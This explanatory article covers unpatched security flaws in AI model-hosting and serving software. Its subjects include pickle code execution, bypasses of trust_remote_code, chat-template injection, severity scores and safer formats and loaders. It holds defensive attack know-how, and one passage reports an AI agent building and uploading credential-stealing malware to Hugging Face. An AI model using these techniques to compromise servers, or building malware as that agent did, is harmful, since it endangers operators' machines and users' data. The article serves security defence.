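# Unpatched vulnerabilities in AI model-hosting software and how to contain them

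## What is model-hosting software, and when does a flaw in it have no fix?

A model-hosting platform is software, or an online service, that stores machine-learning models, loads them and uses them to answer requests. Public hubs such as Hugging Face mainly store models that people upload for others to download. Serving engines such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are open-source programs that hold a model in memory and compute its answers. A company that runs its own chatbot often downloads a model from a hub and runs it in a serving engine on machines with graphics processors (GPUs).

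All of this software has security flaws. Maintainers usually fix a flaw by publishing a patch, a corrected version that operators install. Some flaws have no patch, either because the maintainers have not released one yet or because they never will. Operators then rely on compensating controls, which lower the risk of a flaw without removing it. Examples include closing a network port and running the software in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. Which controls help depends on where outsiders' data enters the system and what the code that handles the data has permission to do.

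### From a public hub to an answer

Anyone with an account can upload a model to a hub. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) write in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that Hugging Face held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more added daily, and they consider manual review impractical at that rate. A model's repository contains its weights (the numbers that training produced), some configuration files and often Python files. A configuration file could fully describe the standard layers of older networks, but a new attention mechanism has to come with the Python code that implements it, or every user would have to rewrite that code.

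The supplier at this step is therefore a stranger, who may be the model's real author, someone who copied and altered a popular model, or someone who hijacked a reputable account. Even if the hub's copy is clean, somebody may have tampered with the files on the way to the user's disk.

Downloading a model only puts files on disk. The risk starts with loading, when a library reads the weights into memory and builds the model from them. If the weights are in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, reading the file can run code. If the repository has custom model code and the user has switched on the option that permits it, the library imports and runs that code. Either way, a stranger's code runs with the same privileges as any Python program the user starts, so it can read the user's files and open network connections. Siddiq and colleagues found that assumptions about safety at this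 step are circular: users rely on the platform's defaults and on download counts, platforms rely on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to isolate and verify what they upload.

Once the model is in memory, several processes work together to answer requests. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds. An API server receives requests over the web, turns text into tokens and fetches any images. An engine core runs the scheduler, which selects the requests the model works on at each step. A worker process for each GPU loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A server with four GPUs typically runs six processes, and one layout with eight GPUs runs 17. The API servers and engine cores exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library.

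The split between processes exists to increase throughput and keep tasks separate, and vLLM does not present it as a way to contain an intruder. On a single machine, the processes normally run under the account that started the server, so an attacker who controls one has the privileges of them all. Using several machines increases the exposure because data then arrives over a network. vLLM's *Security* calls all communication between machines "insecure by default" and leaves it to the operator to put them on an isolated network.

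The engine also keeps a cache of intermediate results, the KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Requests from different customers can share this cache, so the data used to answer one customer may come from another. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, used a tool that sent vLLM and SGLang streams of overlapping requests, varied the timing and watched for crashes, stalls and corrupted answers. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers had confirmed ten. In one case, a request picked up stale cache entries from another request, and the model confidently gave a value from that other request's prompt. In another, one customer's valid request made other customers wait 1,361 times as long for a first token, then stalled their requests completely. These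 failures required only ordinary access to the API.

vLLM keeps files in cache directories on disk as well, and it loads them without checking their integrity, although some of the formats can run code. Anyone who can write to those directories is in effect a supplier of code.

Plugins run inside the server and come from the operator or from third parties the operator has chosen to trust. vLLM loads every installed general plugin unless the operator narrows the set, but plugins that add new web addresses to the API load only if the operator names them. According to the documentation, operators should treat these plugins as part of the server's own trusted code.

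The last step is the public API, which accepts prompts, settings and image links from anyone who can send a request. In vLLM, an API key protects only addresses under certain prefixes. The server answers requests to other addresses without a key, including requests that pause generation or update the model's weights. The server also fetches linked images itself, so unless the operator restricts the permitted domains, a stranger can use a link to make it contact internal services that the stranger could not reach directly. The vLLM project recommends a reverse proxy, a program that sits in front of the engine and passes on only requests to addresses on an approved list.

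### How to read a severity score

Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. In model-hosting software, it often happens through deserialization, which rebuilds objects in memory from stored or transmitted bytes. A pickle file contains both data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and a program carries out those instructions as it reads the file, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers.

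Whether such behaviour counts as a flaw depends on the security boundary, the line inside which a system trusts every user and machine. vLLM's maintainers draw that line around the private network that connects its machines. A message that runs code is serious if it comes from outside that network, but the maintainers may not consider it a flaw if it comes from inside.

A reported vulnerability receives a public identifier, its CVE, and usually a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. The score is calculated from a vector, a short list of ratings that records how an attacker can exploit the flaw and what the attacker gets. Two flaws, both in network messages between parts of a serving system, have different scores. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 for the flaw in LMCache, an add-on that lets engines share a cache. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node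 Cluster Configuration* lists 8.0 for the flaw in V0, vLLM's retired engine.

| Part of the vector | LMCache, 9.8 | vLLM's V0 engine, 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: any machine with a route to the server will do | Adjacent: the attacker needs a place on the same or a neighbouring network |
| Attack complexity | Low: the attack works reliably, without special circumstances | Low |
| Privileges required | None: no login | Low: an ordinary user's rights |
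| User interaction | None: nobody has to click or open anything | None |
| Scope | Unchanged: the rating counts only damage within the flawed component's own domain | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High for all three: the attacker can read, alter or stop what the component controls | High for all three |

A successful attack does the same damage in both columns. The 1.8-point difference comes entirely from where the attacker must launch the attack from and what privileges they need beforehand.

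The LMCache vector does not account for how an operator has set up the software, what firewalls are in place, or how valuable the data on the machine is. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, based the 9.8 score on a server with a routable address. By default the server listens on localhost, where no other machine can reach it, so the score greatly overstates the risk to a default installation. But LMCache's own example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the port on every network interface, and the official container images ran the process as root, the account with full control. An operator who had copied the example faced the worst case but could not have learned this from the score.

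Version 4.0 of CVSS has a field that records only whether an attack depends on a precondition. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) shows that field set to "present" for a 9.2-rated flaw that attackers can exploit in SGLang only if the operator has turned on a debugging port. Operators still have to read the description to learn what the condition is and whether it holds on their own server.

### Five reasons for a missing patch

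In the mildest case, the fix has not arrived yet. LMCache had no corrected version when JFrog published the flaw on 7 October 2026, but version 0.5.6, which replaced pickle with a safer message format, was out by 16 October. Operators needed a stopgap for little more than a week.

Sometimes the maintainers do not respond to the people who report flaws. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published six flaws in SGLang with no patch available, after its attempts to coordinate with the project had failed. According to the same notice, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle elsewhere in the code, so work had not necessarily stopped, but operators had no date for a fix to plan around.

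In other cases, the vendor denies there is anything to fix. PyTorch, the library vLLM is built on, can open a port for communication between machines. By default, this port listens on all network interfaces and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. The vLLM project describes this as "known and intentional" on the part of PyTorch's developers, who left out authorization for performance reasons. They intend the feature only for internal networks, so in their view an operator who exposes the port has made the mistake.

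A flaw may also have no fix because the project was abandoned or was research code that nobody undertook to maintain. Sarathi-Serve, a research engine from Microsoft, is a likely example. BeyondMachines' *ShadowMQ exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks enables remote code execution*, an account of flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, listed it as still unpatched. Maintainers of an active project may also leave part of it unpatched. vLLM's maintainers "decided not to fix" the flaw in the V0 engine because the repair was invasive and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advise anyone who still runs V0 across several machines to use a secure network.

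Finally, a feature may exist specifically to run code that a client supplies. SGLang has an option, off by default, that lets clients send custom logit processors, which are pieces of code that adjust how the model chooses its next token. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* reported that this option allows remote code execution (CVE-2026-7304), and there was no patch in May 2026. A complete patch would probably have to remove the option, restrict who may use it or confine the code that it runs.

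A partial fix is harder to spot than any of these, because the flaw is recorded as closed. SGLang put a filter in front of pickle that rejects a list of known dangerous operations, but the list was incomplete, and one of the six flaws in the July notice is a way around it. As long as the engine passes untrusted data to pickle, an attacker needs only one dangerous operation that the list omits. LMCache's developers removed the cause by taking pickle out of the message path altogether.

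These kinds overlap, and a flaw can move from one to another. SGLang's custom logit processor is a feature that runs code, and its maintainers were also silent about it. For an operator, the useful distinction is whether it makes sense to wait for a patch, as it did with LMCache. If a port is open by design or an engine has been abandoned, waiting leaves the flaw in place indefinitely.

### What a taken-over server is worth

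The most obvious thing to steal is computing time. Attackers who find a working key can run their own requests at the owner's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests on to language models. Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication. It also reports that a LiteLLM feature for running custom code gave a logged-in user root access to the host, and from there an attacker could take credentials for the owner's cloud account. Those credentials can be worth more than the GPUs, since they may open storage and databases unrelated to AI.

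Weights are another target, especially when a company has trained or fine-tuned a model it does not publish. One of the SGLang flaws in CERT/CC's notice lets an outsider copy all of a model's weights from a server without API keys. Another exposes API keys under certain settings.

The engine processes prompts in readable form, whatever protection surrounds it. On 8 November 2026, an intruder used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang to take over a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. The engine was running inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep data private even from the machine's operator. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that such an environment does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside it, and that the intruder could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as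 they were processed that day.

The intruder moved from that server to an internal system behind a discontinued chat product and downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users. They also got into 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the protected environment and took chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys were found in logs and had to be revoked. All the data theft that the company confirmed came from this kind of onward movement, which the vectors for both LMCache and SGLang's debugging flaw leave out.

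NEAR AI patched its own servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. As of 10 November, the company had not given a CVE number, listed the affected versions, or said whether the project had released a fix, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). Other SGLang operators knew that someone had used the flaw in a real attack, but not whether their own servers had it.

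## Why does loading a model run code?

A program that loads a model often has to follow instructions that come with the model's weights, the numbers that make up most of it. Whoever wrote those instructions decides what they do. The instructions come in three forms. Weights saved in the pickle format include commands for rebuilding objects, some repositories ship Python files that define the model, and many models come with a template, a short script that formats a conversation before the model reads it.

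### Pickle files are small programs

Pickle can store almost any Python object, including types its designers didn't know about, because each file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions are written for a stack machine, a simple kind of computer that keeps its working values in a pile. Each instruction either puts something on top of the pile or takes things off the top and uses them.

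A date makes a harmless example. If a program pickles the date 5 December 2026, the file contains these instructions, leaving out some bookkeeping:

| Instruction | On the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add the text "datetime" | "datetime" |
| Add the text "date" | "datetime", "date" |
| Take off both texts, import the module called "datetime", find "date" in it and add what was there | Python's function for making dates |
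| Add four bytes: 7, 234, 12, 5 | The function, the four bytes |
| Wrap the bytes up as the input for a function | The function, its input |
| Take off both, call the function with that input and add the result | The date 5 December 2026 |
| Stop, and hand over the top item | Nothing |

The four bytes encode the date: 7 × 256 + 234 is 2026, 12 is the month and 5 is the day.

The danger comes from the instruction that imports a module by name and the one that calls whatever Python found there. By default, Python accepts any name from any module on the machine. Its standard library has functions that delete files or start other programs, and a pickle file can call those just as it calls the function for making dates. The attacker doesn't have to put a program in the file, because the functions are already on the victim's machine. The call happens while Python is still reading the file, so checking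 the finished object is too late.

Python's documentation describes this behaviour and warns people to unpickle only data they trust. It also explains how a class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that specifies which function pickle calls and with what input. Siddiq and colleagues identify this method as the way a model file becomes an attack. Ordinary libraries need it too, because pickle could not otherwise rebuild objects it does not already support. Vulnerability reports therefore usually name the program that passed untrusted data to pickle, not pickle itself.

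A patch that removed the call instruction would break harmless files too. When PyTorch saves weights in its pickle-based format, the pickle calls a PyTorch function to rebuild each tensor (a grid of numbers) from raw data stored next to it. Without the call instruction, nobody could open those files or the many pickles that have nothing to do with AI. The alternatives are to use a loader that permits only a short list of functions, or a format such as safetensors that contains no instructions. With either one, people may still have old files to handle or keep loading models the old way.

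### Custom model code and the flag that permits it

A safer weights format does not address the risk from the Python files that accompany models with new kinds of components. For example, the repository of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, includes a Python file that defines the model's own configuration type.

When a user loads such a model with Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for this purpose, the library first downloads the configuration file, which can list Python files in the repository and the part of the model that each one defines. If the user has set the `trust_remote_code` option to true, the library then downloads and imports those files. Importing a Python file runs it from top to bottom, so an attacker's commands run even if the model never uses any function in the file.

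The option is off by default. When it is on, the code runs with all the rights of the user's account. On a researcher's laptop, those rights probably include access to cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to other machines. On a server, the code has the rights of the account that runs the serving engine.

The permission also covers code the user has never seen. The author, or someone who has hijacked the author's account, can replace the Python files later, and the next load may run the new ones unless the user has pinned a revision (an exact version of the repository).

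Operators cannot always leave the option off. SGLang's *Rerank models* notes that some supported models may require it. An operator who wants a model that does has to run the model's code, choose another model, or wait for the library's maintainers to add its architecture.

Attackers use model loading to run malicious code. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a tuned version of a small Llama model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by JFrog, reports that the repository contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on would have run that program before the library read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's API key and database password in the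 uploaded data. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

### When the library ignores a refusal

Leaving the option off should mean that none of the repository's Python runs. In 2026, researchers reported several cases where it ran anyway.

The best known is CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that the security company Pluto Security disclosed on 4 June. The company's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to a combination of design decisions. Transformers copied every field of a model's configuration file onto an object in memory, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these internal fields selected the code for attention, the step in which a model calculates how parts of its input relate to each other. Since March 2025, Transformers had also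 been able to fetch faster attention code from the Hugging Face hub. If the field's value looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the Python package from that repository and imported it.

A stranger's configuration file could therefore name an untrusted package, and Transformers would run it without checking `trust_remote_code` or warning the user. Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the problem. The setting that names the package had a public and an internal version. Transformers discarded the public version when it read a configuration file, but removed the internal version only when it wrote one.

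Hugging Face patched this flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, three months before SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) and other news articles made it public. The flaw affects versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, through the 5.2 series, but only installations that also had the optional `kernels` package were vulnerable.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected versions in the six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of machines at risk, because the optional package had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period, less than 1% as many, and automated systems often download the same package many times. Pluto Security argues, plausibly, that the package is most common on GPU servers, where the most valuable credentials are.

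Many users were slow to upgrade. Corrected versions took 32 days to overtake affected ones in downloads. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads, or seven to eight million. Pluto Security blames the delay on a release note that gave the fix so little prominence that many users had no reason to hurry.

Other flaws had the same effect by different means. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) concerns Transformers 5.2.0 and LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. A setting nested inside a LightGlue model's configuration could override the user's refusal to run custom code. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three more such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

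A serving engine can also undo the refusal. NVD's *CVE-2026-7669 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how SGLang did this in versions up to 0.5.9. When an operator left the option off, SGLang first tried to load the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, with that setting. If Transformers returned only a generic substitute, SGLang tried again with the option on and logged nothing. As of 5 May 2026, the entry named no corrected version, and SGLang's developers had not answered the people who reported the flaw. SGLang required Transformers 5.3.0 at the time, the version that fixed CVE-2026-4372, so an operator with the corrected library and the right setting could still have run a stranger's tokenizer code.

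Another flaw in Transformers saves code without running it. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 save one kind of Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user declines, the library does not run the file but leaves it in the cache. CERT/CC warns that if a system reuses its cache, a later load that the user does trust could pick up the file. On 1 September 2026, four weeks after CERT/CC notified it, Hugging Face had no patch and had not given CERT/CC a statement.

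The option fails so often because it is a check that programmers have to place before every line that might import a stranger's file, and each new feature, like the downloadable attention code, can add a line without one. Turning the option off is still worthwhile because it blocks the ordinary route that the credential stealer relied on. But it does not separate the repository's code from the rest of the machine, so it doesn't limit what a process can do if some other route is open.

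### Templates inside model files

Some attacks need neither pickle nor a Python file. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each turn begins. A server must put new conversations into the same layout. Layouts differ between models, so developers supply each model with a chat template, usually written in a template language called Jinja2.

A template needs some logic because it has to loop over messages and may treat a system instruction differently from a user's question. Jinja2 provides this logic and also lets a template look up the attributes of Python objects. In Jinja2's ordinary mode, a malicious template can follow attributes from one object to another until it reaches functions that run commands. A sandboxed mode blocks this, but the program using the template has to turn it on.

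SGLang used the ordinary mode in its feature that ranks documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, on 20 April 2026. The attacker puts a hostile template in a file in GGUF, a format that llama.cpp and other engines use to store weights and descriptive data together. GGUF contains no pickle, so an operator who had stopped using pickle for safety might well have trusted the file. Loading the model only stores the template. The code runs when SGLang fills in the template to handle a ranking request.

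CERT/CC considers servers that expose the feature to untrusted networks to be most at risk, and one suggested workaround was to restrict access to it. But an employee's ordinary request would trigger a hostile template just as an attacker's would, so loading only models from trusted sources would have addressed the problem more directly for an operator who could not upgrade.

The flaw's severity score doesn't reflect this dependence on the model. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the official record, includes a score of 9.8 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with user interaction rated as "none", even though somebody has to download and load the hostile model before the attack can work. The LightGlue flaw also requires somebody to load a hostile model, but its score of 7.7 is based on a user interaction rating of "required". The scorers evidently disagreed about whether loading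 a model counts as user interaction, so comparing the two scores is of little use to an operator.

SGLang has since fixed CVE-2026-5760. The project accepted a fix on 29 April. The official record supports this date, as it gained a link to the proposed code change that day. CERT/CC's notice, last revised on 27 April, still reports no response and no patch. *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated page from the cloud security company Wiz, gives 0.5.11 as the first corrected version and describes the fix as a community contribution.

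The Hacker News (2026) places SGLang's flaw in the same class as a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. The earlier flaw had a severity score of 9.7 and now has a patch. vLLM closed off the same point of attack in late 2025. Each engine has its own code for filling in templates, so a fix in one doesn't protect the others, and a model file that is harmless in one engine may run commands in another.

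Malicious GGUF files appear on Hugging Face, but rarely. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported a researcher's scan of all 3,273,389 public repositories on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, and the researcher judged five repositories malicious. People had downloaded these five 2,428 times. The repositories contained tampered chat templates and a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. In the largest campaign, the program was stored after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that loaders do not read, so loading the model presumably would not have started it.

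### How common is custom model code?

Siddiq and colleagues measured how much Python code people publish with models. From a list of 15 model hubs, they kept the five that were public, fully searchable, and allowed models to include their own loading code. On four, they looked for repositories with a "custom code" tag or file names that the loading libraries recognise. The fifth, OpenMMLab, has its own library for loading custom models, so they included every repository there.

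They then narrowed the code to what could run while a model loads, since repositories often contain old scripts that nobody runs. To do this, they used a program to trace function calls, starting from the files that a library opens first. This left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files, which they scanned with four tools. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL check for insecure programming, and YARA checks for byte patterns associated with malware. The four right-hand columns show the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool found at least one match.

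| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

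Custom code is thus unusual on the large hubs, but about 46,000 repositories use it in total. Some are probably duplicates, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from other sites in 2024. On Hugging Face, the number of new custom-code repositories per month grew from dozens in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Of all the custom-code models there, 64% generate text, and companies run models of this kind as chatbots.

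Siddiq and colleagues mainly measured coding weaknesses, which are habits that make mistakes more likely or their effects worse. The percentages on the right are easy to misread as rates of exploitable flaws or malicious code. An exploitable flaw gives an outsider a practical way to do something they should not be able to do, and malicious code is written to do harm.

On Hugging Face, 78% of the matches from the code scanner Bandit were for assertions, lines that stop a program when a condition is false. Assertions can make a program fragile, but they rarely help an attacker. A more relevant 3,803 matches were for code that downloads further files from the hub without adequate checks. A user could carefully review a repository containing such code and still run something different the next day.

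Semgrep's matches are closer to real attacks. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe deserialization, mostly pickle, and another 19% involved running text as code. Whether an attacker can exploit one of these depends on where the input comes from. When a model's Python code unpickles a file from its own repository, the author gains no new access, since the author's code is already running. But if the file comes from somewhere else, whoever controls it gains the same access as the author.

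On Hugging Face, 98% of CodeQL's matches were warnings that the time a program takes to compare secrets could reveal them. Many of these are probably false alarms, because code that defines a neural network seldom handles passwords. According to the study, such findings may not be exploitable.

YARA did not find clear evidence of malware either. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. The next most common were for code that detects virtual machines. Some malware does this to avoid being studied, but so does some legitimate software for other reasons. Siddiq and colleagues call these matches malicious code in their conclusion but describe them only as indicators in their results section. They did not confirm that any repository was malicious. They cite a count of confirmed cases from MalHug, an earlier detection project that found 91 malicious models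 and nine malicious dataset scripts.

They also ran four scanners that people use to vet models: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None flagged anything in the code that could run during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, because these scanners mostly examine saved model files, not the Python files next to them. A hub can therefore show a clean scan for a repository even if the scanner never properly examined its riskiest files.

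The tracing method can also miss some imports, because it only reads the code and a Python program can decide which file to import while it runs. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their numbers as a lower bound on how much code can run.

### What the hubs check and what developers believe

As of October 2025, the five hubs differed widely in how they handled code in models. Hugging Face had the most safeguards. It scanned every upload for known malware, dangerous pickles and leaked passwords, marked infected files, and showed a banner on models that need `trust_remote_code`, but its sample code for loading a model had no warning next to that option. It also gave organisations verified badges, which confirm who runs an account but not that its code is safe.

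OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution before accepting it, which was feasible because it had only 16 repositories but would be impractical for a hub with two million. PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and its documentation included the reminder that "models are programs". ModelScope warned users only after the download, and OpenCSG relied on community guidelines. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on any hub except Hugging Face, and none of the five hubs ran custom code in a comprehensive sandbox.

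Even where models are scanned, the scan happens after upload, so somebody may load the model first. Scans can also miss things. The agent that JFrog tracked uploaded a second model a few hours after its first attempt in November 2026. This model contained no weights, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

Users who choose repositories by popularity are no safer. Pluto Security describes a 2026 case in which a repository containing a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. It was downloaded about 244,000 times in under 18 hours, before its removal. The attack worked only if the victim ran a script by hand, which a cautious engineer might have refused to do.

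Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch equivalent. Many users believed that the option only lets the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision and thought that doing one took care of the other. Pinning fixes which version of the code the library downloads, while `trust_remote_code` determines whether the library runs it, so users need to consider both. Some also assumed that the option works the same way for every model and library, although support varies.

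These discussions show what kinds of misunderstanding exist, but not how common they are among all users, since people who have no trouble with an option seldom write about it. In many of the posts, developers raised problems unrelated to security, complaining that a model would not load or that the option they set in their own program did not reach the library that needed it. They switched the option on to get rid of an error message.

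Other developers understood the risk and tried to avoid the option, sometimes because a benchmark or a company policy prohibited it. They copied repositories and edited the Python files, or changed the library's internals so that it no longer required the option. A developer who does this has to maintain the altered copy and may have to add later security fixes by hand.

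## Can safer file formats, restricted loaders and scanners replace a patch?

An operator with no patch to install can still limit what reaches the vulnerable code by accepting only model files that contain no instructions, reading pickle files with a loader that permits very few functions, or scanning files before anyone loads them. These measures help against hostile model files, but none repairs the flaw. Safer file formats and hub scanners also don't stop a pickle that arrives in a network request.

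### Files that contain only numbers

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header, written in the plain-text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. To load it, a program reads the header and copies the numbers from the listed positions into memory. No field in the file can make the program import or call a Python function. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that loading takes very few kinds of operation and that independent audits support the format's reputation for security.

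A weights-only format is safe because it leaves out custom model code, tokenizer code and chat templates, which have to come from other files. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that weights-only files only shift the problem of trust to whoever supplies the model's code.

Many models are not available in a safe format. Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, about 45% of them contained a pickle file, and 21% had models only in that format. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

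A converted model can still be unsafe, because developers often leave the old pickle file next to the new one for older software. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. People who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle too. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle that stored the training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors. An operator therefore has to download only the safetensors files, or delete the pickles before any program can load them.

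If a model exists only as a pickle, the operator has to load it once to convert it. An ordinary loader runs whatever code the file contains, so the safest place to do the conversion is a throwaway machine with no credentials and no network connection. The operator loads the model there, saves the weights as safetensors, copies out only that file and destroys the machine. A credential stealer in the pickle would still run, but it would find no credentials and could not send data over the network.

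Converting a pickle file to safetensors still leaves some risk, because any hostile code in the pickle runs in the same process that writes the new file. That code could save another pickle under a safetensors name, though a strict safetensors reader on a clean machine would reject it. It could also change the weights so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs, which no check of the file format would reveal. Conversion also discards anything that is not a tensor, so some models will not work afterwards.

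### Loaders that permit only listed functions

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, introduced in November 2022 and on by default since version 2.6, can read many pickles without running hostile code. It lets a pickle use only the functions on an allowlist, which contains little more than what PyTorch needs to rebuild tensors and simple values. If a file refers to any other function, the loader stops with an error before calling it.

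The short list also blocks harmless models. Kellas and colleagues traced the functions that models use in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15%), at least one model needed a function that `weights_only` does not permit, often from a major library such as NumPy. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but they must work out for themselves which are safe.

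Some library maintainers avoid the complaints by turning off the protection. The language-processing library flair does this in its own loading function, so its users are unprotected even with a current PyTorch and default settings. Hugging Face's scanner marks some imports in one popular flair model as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

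PickleBall produces an allowlist tailored to each library. Before anyone loads a model, the tool reads the library's source code, starting from the class that defines its models. It records every type of object that the class can contain, then examines those types in the same way. If a type specifies a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds that function. The resulting policy has two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and one of functions that it may call. Across 16 libraries, the policies allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

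PickleBall's loader then enforces the policy. When a pickle imports a name that is not on the list, the loader substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains leftover training data that the policy missed.

In a test with 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, PickleBall blocked every malicious one and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's default list also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 harmless models (62.3%). PickleBall's advantage came from four libraries for which `weights_only` loaded nothing. However, 36 of the 51 models for YOLOv11, an image-recognition library, failed to load, mostly because they referred to the same code by inconsistent names. Generating a policy took less than 30 seconds per library, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand.

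The perfect blocking rate doesn't measure how well the policy would stop files designed to get past it, because none of the 84 attackers had designed one. An attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on a pickle allowlist, but they didn't rule one out.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) got 961 of 1,000 malicious models past `weights_only`, but only after the victim had installed a Python package from the attacker that replaced a module on PyTorch's allowlist with a doctored version. Anyone who installs such a package has already put the attacker's code on the machine, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust a model page's installation instructions. Of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, 31 had a file listing packages to install.

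### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

SafeUnpickler, SGLang's incomplete pickle filter, uses a denylist, so it permits every function its developers have not listed as dangerous. To complete the list, they would have to find every function on the machine that can run a command, directly or through another function, and each newly installed package can add more.

Pradhan and colleagues showed how much the choice of list matters by running 57 malicious pickles, built around lesser-known functions, through several tools. PickleScan and ModelScan both use denylists; PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none, whereas `weights_only` refused all 57.

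A longer denylist can cause more false alarms, because many functions are harmful only with certain inputs. Both scanners list `getattr`, which looks up part of an object. Ali and Case (2026) found in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that this caused false alarms on 16 of the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall dataset.

The gap in SGLang's list was assigned CVE-2026-15969. SGLang can load a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model, directly from a client's request, and it accepts the adapter as a pickle. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can get a harmful pickle past the filter and run commands without logging in. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 and, as of 31 July 2026, no known exploitation. The attack doesn't require the operator to download a hostile model, so permitting only safetensors files would not help. Since an adapter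 consists of tensors, an allowlist for this feature could probably be about as short as PyTorch's.

CVE-2026-15976 lets pickle files bypass a working allowlist. When SGLang updates a model's weights from a Hugging Face repository, it can fall back to PyTorch's loader with `weights_only`, the setting that enforces the allowlist, switched off. Any pickle it reads this way can run code. Intruder, a security company, lists a score of 9.8 for this flaw too, with no login or user action required.

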